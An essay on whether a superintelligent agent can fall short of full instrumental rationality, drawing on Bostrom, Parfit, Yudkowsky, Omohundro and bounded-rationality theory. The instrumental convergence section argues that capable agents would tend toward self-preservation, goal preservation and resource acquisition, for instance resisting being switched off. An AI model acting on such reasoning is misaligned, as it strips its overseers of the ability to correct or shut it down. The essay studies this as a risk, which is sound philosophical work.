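# Can a superintelligent agent be imperfectly rational? Instrumental rationality and full rationality

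## What intelligence, instrumental rationality and full rationality mean

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as a hypothetical agent whose intellect greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. In *The Superintelligent Will*, a paper on how intelligence and motivation relate in artificial agents, Bostrom (2012) wrote that an agent could be "extremely intelligent, even superintelligent, without having full instrumental rationality in every domain". People who discuss such agents, however, often assume that they would be perfectly rational, meaning that they would always pick the best available means to whatever they wanted.

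Bostrom makes the remark in brackets and offers no argument for it. If it is true, an agent could outthink humans in almost every area and still choose badly by its own standards in some area. This matters for the paper's two theses and for how well anyone could predict such an agent's behavior.

### The two theses

The orthogonality thesis concerns final goals, the things an agent pursues for their own sake. Bostrom calls intelligence and final goals "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", meaning that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A brilliant agent might want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, or to compute digits of pi forever. Bostrom allows some weak constraints, since a very simple mind may lack the memory for a very complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that urgently wants to become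 stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is only about what is possible, so it leaves open how hard it would be to give a superintelligence a particular goal, such as human welfare.

David Hume thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, an agent could learn every fact without acquiring a new final goal. This view supports Bostrom's thesis, but Bostrom does not rely on it. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, a strong enough standing desire could override them, or a highly intelligent agent might never hold them.

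In his instrumental convergence thesis, Bostrom argues that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate goals, because these would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He discusses five: staying in existence, keeping one's present final goals, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology and acquiring more resources. The sand-counting agent, for example, has a reason to stay in existence even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake, because it can't count sand once somebody has switched it off.

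This second thesis depends on instrumental rationality in a way that orthogonality does not. Bostrom expects convergence to become a better guide to behaviour as intelligence rises, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise the true instrumental reasons for its actions. An agent with a gap in its instrumental rationality might miss some of those reasons, or recognise them and not act on them. The bracketed remark is therefore in slight tension with the convergence thesis, but the two do not contradict each other, because Bostrom qualified the thesis with words like "likely" and "many".

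### Intelligence without the rest of rationality

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which he treats as roughly the same as instrumental rationality. He framed the orthogonality thesis in terms of intelligence because some philosophers use "rationality" in a more demanding sense, in which a rational person must choose means well and also want things that it makes sense to want. Anyone who used the word that way could immediately reject a thesis about rationality and final goals, since some goals would make a person irrational however skilfully he pursued them.

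Bostrom kept the narrow definition in the 2014 book, and Danaher (2014), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1*, reads him as having nothing value-laden in mind. Some defenders of the thesis think even the word "intelligence" has too many connotations. The preferred term in *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* is "efficiency" or "instrumental rationality", meaning the ability to solve problems effectively with limited knowledge and resources. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* identifies three conceptions of intelligence in Bostrom's book: the ability to perform most or all of the cognitive tasks that humans can, a single quantity that measures general cognitive power, and the means-ends skill of the 2012 paper. The choice among them affects how plausible the bracketed remark sounds. Someone who pictures intelligence as a single quantity will find it hard to see how an agent far above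 the human level could have a weak spot, while someone who pictures a collection of skills will expect some to be weaker than others.

To separate instrumental rationality from full rationality, Bostrom borrows an example that Parfit (1984) used in *Reasons and Persons* against the idea that desires are beyond rational criticism. A man cares greatly about the quality of his future experiences, and he cares equally about every part of his future, except that he is indifferent to any pain or pleasure that will come on a future Tuesday. Offered a painful operation next Tuesday or a much milder one on Wednesday, he chooses Tuesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more and accepts that he himself will be the one in pain. He also knows that Tuesday is only part of a conventional calendar, and he holds no other belief that might justify his choice. Parfit concludes that "preferring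 the worse of two pains, for no reason, is irrational."

Parfit argued against what he called the Instrumental Theory, the view that a person has most reason to do whatever would best fulfil his present desires, whatever those are. This theory assesses only means. He preferred what he called the Critical Present-aim Theory, which also links reasons to desires but adds that some desires are irrational in themselves and that reason may require others. He thought irrational desires might persist even in someone who knew the facts and thought clearly, and that a complete theory of rationality should still count them as irrational.

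Bostrom takes no position on whether the man is irrational, but says he is not necessarily unintelligent. The man could predict, plan and choose means impeccably, for example by finding the best surgeon at the best price for the following Tuesday, and fall short only in some sensitivity to what Bostrom calls "objective reason". Bostrom makes a similar point about morality. Even if there are objective moral facts, and nobody could fully comprehend them without wanting to act on them, a superintelligence might lack the faculty needed to comprehend them, and might plan very well for a terrible goal.

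The bracketed remark comes directly after this, and its "also" marks a change of subject. Until then, Bostrom has imagined agents with impeccable instrumental rationality that lack something else. In the brackets, he imagines agents that lack some instrumental rationality.

In *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality*, Danaher (2012) called Bostrom's treatment of the Tuesday case a "dubious definitional game". Danaher argued that if the example works at all, it is because someone very skilled at prediction and planning could not stay indifferent to his own future Tuesdays. The complaint about definitions seems weak, since Bostrom says openly that he wants the concept most relevant to what a system will do, and an agent with indefensible aims can still be powerful. The point about planning is stronger than it looks, because the man in Parfit's story cares about his pain in the normal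 way throughout each Tuesday. On Monday he would pay to move the operation to Tuesday, and just after midnight he would pay again to move it off, which is hard to call impeccable planning.

Chappell (2009) gives a cleaner case in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, a reply to the philosopher Sharon Street, who had defended the indifferent man. Chappell imagines someone whose preferences stay the same all week. Pain feels just as bad to him on a Tuesday as on a Wednesday, but he gives no weight to pain that falls on a Tuesday, simply because it is a Tuesday. Chappell finds this man as irrational as Parfit found the original. But his Monday plans never clash with his Tuesday ones, so he is the example Bostrom needs of someone whose means fit his ends and who can be criticized only for the ends themselves.

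### Three ways to fall short

An agent can lack skill in a domain, which is any class of problems where an observer can judge its skill separately. A gifted surgeon may lose money on shares year after year because she is bad at choosing investments, even though she wants the money as much as other investors do and reads the same newspapers. Lack of skill differs from lack of information. Kolodny and Brunero, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), describe a woman who wants a gin and tonic and mixes the tonic with petrol because she believes the bottle contains gin. Her choice fits her ends and her beliefs, so one such mistake doesn't count against her rationality, although making it with every bottle, in good light, would.

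An agent can also have preferences or beliefs that conflict. Kolodny and Brunero mention a man whose strongest desire is for health but who lights a cigarette out of habit. Kiesewetter and Worsnip, in *Structural Rationality*, describe someone who believes that he is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that he has overcooked the eggs. More skill at either activity would not remove these conflicts.

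Finally, an agent can have ends that reason might condemn. Someone who puts off the dentist, knowing that the pain will be worse in a month, may have no false beliefs and just care less about pain that is further in the future. Parfit notes that many writers call this very common attitude irrational. Kolodny and Brunero describe a more extreme case, a madman who wants a nuclear war above all else, knows which button will start one, and intends to press it. His desires, beliefs and intentions fit together perfectly, so whatever is wrong with him lies in what he wants.

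Bostrom's bracketed remark is about instrumental rationality "in every domain", so it mainly concerns lack of skill, as in an agent that is superb at most things but chooses means poorly in some domains. It also covers conflicting preferences or beliefs when they lead an agent to serve its own ends badly. It does not cover ends that reason might condemn, because an agent can serve such ends flawlessly.

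Bostrom himself gives a reason to think a very intelligent agent could keep conflicting beliefs. If an agent's degrees of belief break the rules of probability, a bookmaker can offer it a set of bets that each look favourable but together guarantee a loss. But an agent that expects to meet no such bookmaker, or that never bets, stands to lose little, and it saves effort by leaving its beliefs inconsistent. Bostrom sees no general reason for an agent to seek improvements in its thinking that would not help it.

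### Expected utility and its axioms

Decision theorists have a precise account of what it takes for preferences to fit together. Steele and Stefánsson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), explain it with three holidays. Suppose that a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. To find out how much she likes Bangkok compared with the other two, offer her a lottery in which she wins a trip to Cardiff with some probability and a trip to Amsterdam otherwise. Suppose she is indifferent between Bangkok and the lottery when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4. Set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and that of Cardiff at 1. The lottery is then worth

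1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4,

and Bangkok, which she likes exactly as much, has a utility of 3/4 as well. The sum is the lottery's expected utility: the utility of each possible outcome times its probability, added up. If the chance of Cardiff rose to 0.9, she should prefer the lottery to Bangkok, since 0.9 exceeds 0.75. At a chance of 0.6 she should prefer Bangkok.

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out in 1944 which preferences allow this kind of description. They used four axioms:

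- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then it likes C at least as much as A.
- Independence: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, it still does so when each comes mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third option.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, then some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B, so that small changes in probability never cause abrupt reversals.

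An agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if we can assign numbers to outcomes so that the agent always ranks lotteries by their expected utility. The numbers are unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, much as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Such preferences are coherent. The agent need not calculate anything; it behaves "as if" it were maximising a utility function, as Levine (2026) puts it in *Math for AI Safety*.

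The theorem puts almost no limit on what the agent values. Chappell's man can satisfy every axiom with a utility function that counts each unit of pain as −1 on most days and 0 on a Tuesday. Ten units of pain on Tuesday then have a utility of 0 and one unit on Wednesday has a utility of −1, so he maximises expected utility by choosing Tuesday. Steele and Stefánsson describe the theory as a minimal account of rationality, which sets aside whether desires are appropriate and whether beliefs are reasonable. For the same reason, coherence does not guarantee skill. The surgeon may rank every portfolio consistently and still be wrong year after year about which shares will rise.

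Philosophers also dispute whether rationality requires all four axioms. Completeness looks doubtful when the options are very different: a sensible person may be unable to compare teaching two more people to read with enabling two more people to reach the age of sixty. The French economist Maurice Allais published an example in 1953 that challenges independence. Someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets. One option pays $2,400 whatever the ticket. The other pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34, and $2,400 on the remaining 66. Many people take the certain $2,400. If both options are changed so that the last 66 tickets pay nothing, many people choose the option with the $2,500 prize. Independence rules out this pair of choices, because in each comparison the 66 tickets pay the same whichever option one takes, yet people who choose this way do not seem foolish. Transitivity is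 easier to defend, since an agent with cyclic preferences may trade its way round the cycle and end up poorer (a "money pump"). So whether a violation is evidence of bad choosing depends on the axiom and on what the agent loses by violating it.

### "Virtually all" and "every"

The bracketed remark seems to follow easily from Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. A superintelligence must greatly exceed humans in *virtually all* domains of interest, so it could be ordinary or worse in a few, whereas full instrumental rationality in *every* domain allows no exceptions. The two also require different levels of performance. An agent could be far better than any human at planning a supply chain and still miss the best plan available to it.

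These definitions therefore allow a superintelligent agent to fall short in some areas. They do not specify how large the shortfalls would be, whether they would recur in the same direction, or whether a human could spot them in advance. Bostrom's wording covers both an agent whose only weakness is composing limericks and one that regularly misjudges how people will respond to its plans, though the second would be more worrying.

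### Three views

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, expects a superintelligence to be what he calls efficient relative to humans, meaning that within a domain it makes no real error that people could systematically predict. Theorists of bounded rationality conclude that no physical agent can be fully rational in every domain, because computation takes time and memory, and no such agent has an unlimited supply of either. Levine considers the assumption of unlimited computation a serious drawback of the classical picture of agents as maximisers of expected utility. Philosophers who side with Parfit about the Tuesday case hold that full rationality governs ends as well as means, which raises the possibility that a sufficiently rational agent would be unable to keep some final goals.

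These views are partly compatible. A superintelligence might make errors in every domain because computation takes time and other resources, and people might still be unable to predict any of those errors, as Yudkowsky expects. Proponents of the three views disagree about whether the pressure to avoid losses makes an agent coherent throughout, or only where something in its surroundings exploits incoherence. They also disagree about whether errors disappear as ability grows, a question on which people, Go programs and language models all provide some evidence. They differ too over what an unevenly rational agent would mean for the orthogonality thesis, and over how much anyone could predict about an agent that serves its ends well in most domains and badly in a few.

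## The view that a superintelligence makes no error people can predict

Yudkowsky holds that a person who thinks he has found a flaw in a superintelligence's plan before it acts has nearly always misjudged the plan. If Yudkowsky is right, the shortfall that Bostrom allowed for in his bracketed remark could exist without helping anyone predict or outwit the agent.

He developed this view in the 2010s in articles for Arbital, a website that explained technical subjects. He built on an argument that the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had made in 2007.

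### Efficiency relative to an observer

In Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, Yudkowsky defines efficiency relative to an observer and within a domain. An agent is epistemically efficient if the observer can't predict which way its estimates will be off. It is instrumentally efficient if its strategy always achieves at least as much expected utility, by the agent's own preferences, as the best strategy the observer can think of.

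The same agent can therefore be efficient relative to a beginner but not to an expert, or efficient at chess but not at cookery. Yudkowsky calls an agent efficient, without qualification, if it is efficient relative to all of humanity in every domain, and he thinks such an agent would almost surely be superintelligent. But a superintelligence is not necessarily efficient in this sense, because by Bostrom's definition it may still be weak in a few domains, so Yudkowsky needs an argument that people could not predict its errors in those domains either.

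He illustrates epistemic efficiency with the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. A superintelligence could not know the exact number. But nobody should expect to know beforehand that its estimate will be 10% too high, because the superintelligence could follow the same reasoning and correct the estimate itself. Its error might be large, but people would have no idea whether the estimate was too high or too low.

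Share prices are the closest familiar comparison. Someone who believes he can reliably predict 10% changes over a month in the share prices of large American companies is mistaken. Other traders who foresaw a rise would already have bought the shares and pushed up the price. Prices turn out to be wrong, sometimes drastically, but hardly anyone can tell in advance which ones or in which direction.

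Yudkowsky uses chess to illustrate instrumental efficiency, because a market produces estimates but doesn't choose strategies. When a modern chess program makes a move that looks odd to an ordinary player, the player should conclude that the move is better than it looks. His only useful explanation is that the move gave the program the best chance of winning, not that the program likes to move its pawns. A grandmaster with hours to think might still find a better move. Yudkowsky wrote that he knew of no agent that was instrumentally efficient relative to people in general, outside very limited domains such as noughts and crosses. The example works less well for Go, where people have since found ways to beat superhuman programs.

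Efficiency lets people rule out some plans without knowing which one an agent will choose. Suppose someone claims that a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary agent whose only final goal is to have as many paperclips as possible, would carry out a plan that yields a million. You think of another plan that would yield two million. You can then conclude that the agent won't use the first plan, unless yours has a flaw you missed or the first is better than it looks. The agent might not use your plan either, since it may have a better one.

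This standard is demanding because the agent must be able to think of every useful hypothesis and strategy that people can. If people could think of the true hypothesis about a subject and the agent could not, people would make better predictions about that subject. Bostrom's superintelligence, which cannot comprehend moral facts, would be inefficient about morality if such facts exist and people can grasp them.

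Large companies are powerful but not efficient. A company's share price often rises just after it fires its chief executive or abandons some other mistake that many traders had recognised for years. The mistake persisted because the traders could not make money by correcting it. By contrast, anyone who notices a mispriced share can profit by trading until the price is right. The comparison with share prices therefore holds only where something rewards the correction of errors, so Yudkowsky needs a reason to think that something will correct a superintelligence's errors.

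### Why an agent would repair itself

Omohundro answered that the agent would do it. His *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007) starts from a weakness in arguments that begin with axioms, like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, which is that an AI system that came from a complicated process might not obey anybody's axioms.

Omohundro therefore argued from wasted resources instead of from the axioms. Anything an agent wants to do takes space, time, matter and free energy, which is energy that can do useful work. He defined a "vulnerability" as anything that uses up these resources with no benefit from the agent's own point of view. Vulnerabilities can arise when an agent knows the outcome of each choice, when it knows only the odds, as at roulette, and when it has to estimate the odds, as at a horse race. He then stated the theorem that an agent with no vulnerabilities must behave as if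 it maximised expected utility.

Evolution produces rational behaviour only in situations that actually occur. Omohundro gives the example of a male bird that saw its reflection in the shiny bumper of his car, took it for a rival and attacked it for hours. The bird came back every day for a month. If the species had evolved among shiny bumpers, males that ignored their reflections would have left more offspring than males that attacked them. Omohundro thought that people, too, are irrational in situations that seldom arose while humans were evolving.

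Competition between people has the same limit. In a talk the following year, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro pointed out that rivals put pressure only on the weaknesses they are currently exploiting. A self-improving AI system could examine its own structure for weaknesses that nobody had exploited yet, and it would have an incentive to remove all of them, "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources".

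This argument is more convincing about what the agent would want than about what it could do. Almost any agent has a reason to stop wasting its resources, but it first has to find the waste, using the same faculties that produced it.

### The taxi rides and the switch

In Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, Yudkowsky gives two examples of the losses that incoherent preferences can cause. The first is a variant of one of Omohundro's. An agent prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose, and it will pay $50 for a taxi each time it can move to a city it prefers. Starting in Berkeley, it takes a taxi to San Francisco, then to San Jose, then back to Berkeley. It has spent $150 to return to where it began, and it may make the same trip again.

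Each ride makes sense given the preference behind it. But if the agent cares about money, or about anything money can buy, the round trip leaves it worse off than staying in Berkeley would have. Decision theorists say that staying put dominates the trip. This criticism doesn't depend on which city is best, because any consistent ranking of the three would have saved the agent its $150.

The other example is a simplified variant of the Allais lottery, in which people's choices violated the independence axiom. Two ten-sided dice produce a number from 00 to 99. Experimenters ask some people to choose between gambles 1A and 1B, and others to choose between 2A and 2B.

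| Gamble | Winning numbers | Prize | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 00 to 99 | $1 million | 100% |
| 1B | 10 to 99 | $5 million | 90% |
| 2A | 90 to 99 | $1 million | 10% |
| 2B | 91 to 99 | $5 million | 9% |

Most people choose 1A from the first pair and 2B from the second. No utility function fits both choices. Set the utility of nothing at 0 and that of $1 million at 1, and write *x* for the utility of $5 million. Someone who prefers 1A to 1B must have

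1 > 0.9*x*, so *x* < 10/9.

Someone who prefers 2B to 2A must have

0.09*x* > 0.1, so *x* > 10/9.

Suppose that a man with both preferences is about to play one of the second pair of gambles, and a switch determines which one. The switch is at A, so he has a 10% chance of $1 million. He prefers 2B, so he pays one cent to move the switch to B, which gives him a 9% chance of $5 million.

The experimenter then rolls the first die, for the tens digit. Nine times out of ten it shows something other than 9, and the man gets nothing wherever the switch is. If it shows 9, then with the switch at B he will win $5 million unless the second die shows 0, so his chance has risen from 9% to 90%. With the switch at A, he would get $1 million for certain. This is the choice between 1A and 1B, and he prefers 1A, so he pays another cent to move the switch back.

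He ends up poorer than if he had left the switch alone, however the dice fall. If the first die doesn't show 9, he wins nothing either way and loses one cent. If it does, he wins $1 million either way and loses two cents. His average loss is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 cents.

Yudkowsky had used the same switch in *The Allais Paradox*, a 2008 blog post, with prizes of $24,000 and $27,000. The trick works only on someone who doesn't look ahead, since a man who foresaw that he would pay to move the switch back could leave it at A and keep his money. *On The Independence Axiom*, a 2026 post, argues more generally that an agent can give up independence without becoming exploitable. Exploitation is harder to avoid in the taxi example, because the traveller's circular preferences make him want to be somewhere else wherever he is.

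Incoherent choices can leave an agent worse off by its own standards even when nobody is trying to exploit it. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Yudkowsky describes a hospital administrator who has $100 million to spend and cares only about how many lives he saves. For $1 million he can buy a liver that will save one child. For $10,000 he can train nurses in hygiene, which will save an expected 100 lives. If he bought the liver and turned down the training, he would save 99 fewer people than if he did the reverse, and he would spend $990,000 more.

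The administrator must behave as if he put a consistent price on a life, apart from complications with options too large for his budget. Otherwise, he could save more people by spending the same money differently. He needn't have a price in mind, and might be horrified by the idea of one.

Yudkowsky says that these demonstrations are not proofs, and he refers readers to the work of the statistician Abraham Wald for a theorem. In his complete class theorem, Wald showed, roughly, that any rule for acting on observations either makes the same choices as someone who starts with some set of probabilities and updates them correctly, or does worse than a rule that makes such choices.

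### From avoidable losses to unpredictable errors

Yudkowsky's argument for the view runs as follows:

1. If an agent's beliefs or preferences are incoherent, then in some situations it will do things that another available option dominates.
2. Strong and general optimisation removes dominated behaviour when a better alternative is cheap to find.
3. If people can predict an error, a better alternative is cheap to find, because people managed to find it.
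4. So people should not expect to name in advance the errors of an agent that has gone through such optimisation.

"Optimisation" here covers any process that makes an agent better at getting results. Programmers who saw their system spend $150 to end up where it started would change it. A training process that rewards good outcomes would favour versions that stayed in Berkeley, and natural selection would do the same for an animal. The agent might also notice what it was spending and change its own habits. None of these processes requires knowledge of decision theory, because each responds to particular losses rather than to irrationality as such.

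Most of the doubt concerns the second step. Training can't penalise an agent for taking a circular taxi ride if the agent never encounters a taxi during training. Yudkowsky accepts that a process could produce great ability without removing some particular form of incoherence. He replies that the agent would remove it later unless it also overlooked the incoherence when trying to improve itself. Critics also doubt that an agent needs complete preferences to avoid losses. If it doesn't, pressure to avoid losses would not remove this kind of departure from expected utility.

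The third step conflates finding an error with removing it. Yudkowsky assumes that an error damaging enough for people to care about would also be damaging enough for the agent to spend resources on removing. That is reasonable if the agent can correct the error by subtracting 10% from an estimate, but less obvious if it would have to rebuild a part of itself that does other useful work.

Yudkowsky points out that the argument also assumes that if people can't predict any particular error, they should reason about the agent as if it were coherent, but this may not follow. Drivers, for example, carry a spare tyre even though they don't know which tyre will burst. Yudkowsky knew of no relevant case in which the assumption would fail, but he listed it as a possible gap in the argument.

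### The exceptions Yudkowsky allows

Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence takes too much computation for any bounded agent, meaning one with limited time and memory. Coherence requires, for example, that the probability of two statements both being true is no higher than the probability of either statement alone. In his example, somebody asks an agent how likely a conjecture is to be true, and it answers 30%. He later asks how likely it is that the conjecture and a certain lemma (a smaller result that helps to prove a larger one) are both true. The agent now sees how the lemma would help to prove the conjecture and answers 40%, which breaks the rule.

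The agent thought of something new between the two questions but received no new evidence. It never believed at any one moment that the pair was more likely than the conjecture alone, because once it saw how the lemma helped, it would have raised its estimate for the conjecture too. But anyone who wrote down its answers could point to the inconsistency. To rule out such cases completely, the agent would have to think of every helpful lemma before answering any question.

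Yudkowsky considers two weaker claims that might hold despite this example. One is that advanced agents will strictly obey some theory of rationality for bounded agents. He finds this plausible, but nobody knows what the theory would be. The other is that people won't be able to predict any specific, large violation in advance, and he thinks practical conclusions should depend on this second claim. To foresee the jump from 30% to 40%, a person would need to know a useful lemma that the agent had missed. If the person could think of the lemma, a superintelligence probably could too.

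He also allows that some inconsistencies might harm an agent so little that fixing them wouldn't be worth even a tiny amount of computing power. People might be able to predict these, but they couldn't use them to make the agent waste resources or to bring about an outcome that it liked less. One example is Bostrom's agent that leaves its probabilities inconsistent because it never meets a bookmaker.

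A more serious exception concerns how the agent is built, because the argument applies only to agents shaped by strong and general optimisation. In Arbital's *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized*, Yudkowsky gives two reasons, either of which would be enough, to expect this of any agent powerful enough to affect humanity's survival. Practical ways of building such an agent tend to involve a great deal of optimisation, and the agent, once built, would probably optimise itself.

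An agent could escape the argument if developers put huge amounts of computing power into algorithms they already understood, and then somehow stopped the resulting system from changing itself or creating other agents. Both conditions would have to hold. Such a system could be very capable and still be incoherent in ways that people could see. Yudkowsky thinks stopping the system from doing these things would be harder than building it.

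He gave a 75% probability to the premise that agents powerful enough to matter in this way will have gone through strong, general optimisation. That figure covers only this premise, and the whole view also needs the other steps. It leaves a 25% chance that the argument doesn't apply to the agents people most want to predict, although such agents might be unpredictable for other reasons.

The figure is hard to interpret because it isn't clear what counts as optimised. Dijkstra's algorithm, for example, is a standard and extremely efficient method for finding the shortest route through a network. One reader could consider a powerful system built from such algorithms highly optimised, while another could consider it a clear case of brute force.

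Yudkowsky also thinks it very likely that at least some possible minds would be highly capable but systematically depart from coherence. And he allows that there may be something better than probability theory and decision theory that humans haven't discovered. For these reasons he advises developers not to let a system's safety depend on its becoming coherent. He also says that developers might be able to build an incoherent agent if they needed one for safety, though with difficulty.

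### A short proof that proves too much

In the discussion beneath the Arbital article on efficiency, one reader offers a proof that a superintelligence would be efficient at every task. It has two premises:

1. An AI will not knowingly be biased, because it would correct any bias it knew about.
2. Superintelligences are by definition better than humans at predicting the errors that remain in their own predictions.

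Suppose people could predict some error in a superintelligence's work. By the second premise, the superintelligence could predict that error too, and by the first, it would already have corrected it. So people can't predict any such error.

The first premise is reasonable for estimates, since an agent that knows its figure is too high can lower it. It is less reliable for actions, because the man who wants above all to be healthy and lights a cigarette out of habit may know exactly what he is doing wrong.

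The proof depends on its second premise, which doesn't follow from Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. That definition allows for exceptions, and a superintelligence's ability to predict its own errors might be one of them. Even if it isn't, an agent can be better at a task overall without doing better every time. If a professional proofreader finds 95 of the 100 mistakes in a manuscript and the author finds 60, the author may still have found some of the five that the proofreader missed.

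The proof works only if a superintelligence would notice every error that any human could predict, in every domain. That is almost the same as being epistemically efficient in every domain, so the premise assumes most of what the proof is supposed to establish.

We also have reason to expect exceptions in the domains where an agent is weak. People who are bad at judging character tend to be bad at telling which of their judgements of character are mistaken, and their friends can often predict their next mistake. A superintelligence with a similar weakness might not recognise it by introspection. It could still notice that its predictions about people kept failing, and correct for this without understanding the cause. But whether it would depends on how often it got clear feedback and how much the failures hindered it. We can't settle that from the definition of superintelligence, so the case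 for efficiency has to rest on the argument from optimisation.

### How Yudkowsky and Soares put it in 2025

Yudkowsky restated the view with Nate Soares in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence* they use the term "relative efficiency", which makes the observer's role clearer. The chess champion Magnus Carlsen is efficient relative to most players but not relative to Stockfish, a chess program.

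They add that efficiency requires a gap in skill so wide that you doubt your own analysis when a move looks bad. An opponent who is only moderately better than you will usually win, but he will sometimes blunder, and you will sometimes be right when you think he has. If a superintelligence had uneven abilities, people could hardly hope to catch its mistakes in domains where it was far ahead of them. But in any domain where it was only a little ahead, or behind, the comparison with Carlsen would give no reason to think that people couldn't catch them.

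The two writers acknowledge that the comparison with share prices has limits. Some of their friends made good money by predicting how COVID lockdowns would affect the stock market before other traders did. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, another part of the supplement, they mention that Warren Buffett made twelve billion dollars in six years from an investment in Bank of America. So a market can be very hard to beat for most shares, most of the time, but not impossible. This standard is weaker than the earlier definition, under which an efficient agent *never* makes an error that the observer can systematically predict. If a superintelligence were efficient only to the degree that markets are, a few people would occasionally predict one of its errors, but most people who thought they had found one would be wrong.

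Yudkowsky and Soares also write that "no finite mind can be perfectly efficient". Roughly speaking, they call an agent inefficient if it spends money for nothing or passes up free money, where "money" can stand for any resource. They illustrate this with Aesop's fox, who jumps for some grapes, can't reach them, and decides they were probably sour. Suppose a rabbit who can jump higher then offers to fetch the grapes for a very small payment, and the fox refuses out of pride. If he wanted the grapes, he should have paid the rabbit, and if he didn't, he shouldn't have spent energy jumping.

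## The view that no physical agent can be rational in every domain

Theorists of bounded rationality think that limits on time and memory prevent any physical agent from being fully rational in every domain. If they are right, every superintelligence would fall short of full instrumental rationality in some domain, and Bostrom could have made his remark stronger.

### The cost of thinking

The economist Herbert Simon coined the term "bounded rationality" in 1957. He was objecting to economists' idea of "economic man", who knows all his options, foresees their results and always picks the best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives chess as one of Simon's examples. In theory a player could choose perfectly by following every line of play to its end, but he would have to examine more positions than there are molecules in the universe. Simon saw no reason to expect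 everyday problems to be easier.

Simon thought people usually "satisfice" instead of maximising. They decide what would be good enough and take the first option that meets that standard, as a driver might take the first parking space within two streets of the theatre. He originally saw this as a poor substitute, adopted by people who "have not the wits to maximize".

The statistician I. J. Good distinguished "type I" rationality, which maximises expected utility, from "type II" rationality, which does so after subtracting the cost of deliberation. An earlier edition of the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry illustrates the difference with an example from another statistician, Leonard Savage. Suppose someone has to bet on a remote digit of pi. The digit follows logically from things he already knows, so the classical theory requires him to compute it, even if the computation would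 cost more than the prize. A sensible person would guess instead, which falls short of type I rationality but may be rational in the type II sense.

The psychologist Amos Tversky wrote in 1969 that a method of choosing that violates transitivity "may prove superior" once we count the effort of comparing options. An agent might therefore do well to keep a quick method of comparison, even if it occasionally leads the agent to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

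Good's standard is hard to meet in practice because an agent must choose the best way to think about each decision, and making that choice also takes thought. In chess, working out which lines of play are most worth examining can take longer than examining them.

### Bounded optimality

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) proposes a standard that avoids this regress. An agent meets the standard by running the best program for its machine, rather than by choosing the best action or the best deliberation. The agent only has to run the program, because finding it is left to the designer or whatever process produces the agent.

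Suppose a program *l* runs on a machine *M* and may find itself in any of a set **E** of environments. Each environment *E* has a probability *p*(*E*), and *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*) is the utility of what happens when the program runs there. The value of the program over the whole set is the average

*V*(*l*, *M*, **E**) = Σ *p*(*E*) × *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*).

An agent is bounded-optimal if its program has the highest value of all the programs that *M* can run:

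best program = argmax *V*(*l*, *M*, **E**), over all programs *l* for *M*.

"Argmax" means the program with the largest value. A perfectly rational agent would have to match or beat every possible way of responding to the environment, including ways that no program on *M* could produce in time. For example, a chess program that searched every line of play would choose perfect moves, but it would lose every tournament game by running out of time.

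The new standard can always be met. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold 2 to the power 67,108,864 different programs. That number is finite, so at least one of the programs must do best at tournament chess. Russell (2017) wrote in *Defining Intelligence* that he had wanted a definition of intelligence that "would necessarily have a solution". In *Humans*, the psychologist Griffiths describes a closely related idea, "resource rationality", as a model of how people with limited cognitive resources should act.

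A bounded-optimal agent can still choose wrongly, as one of Russell and Subramanian's examples shows. An agent has three procedures for making a decision. It must act at a deadline that is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds. If no procedure has finished by then, the agent scores nothing.

| Procedure | Quality of its answer | Chance that it finishes in time | Expected score if run alone |
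|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 0.2 | 80% | 0.16 |
| 5 seconds | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 7 seconds | 0.7 | 30% | 0.21 |

The agent can also run several procedures in a row and use its best answer when the deadline comes. If it runs the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one, it ends up with an answer of quality 0.2 half the time and one of quality 0.5 three times in ten. The expected score is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25, the same as for the 5-second procedure alone. No order scores higher, and every order that scores as high either leaves out the 7-second procedure or starts it too late to finish.

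So in three cases out of ten, the deadline falls after the seventh second, and the agent acts on an answer of quality 0.5 when it had time to find one of quality 0.7. Anyone who knows the program can predict this. But the designer has not made a mistake, because any change that improved those cases would lower the quality of the agent's answers in the other cases by more.

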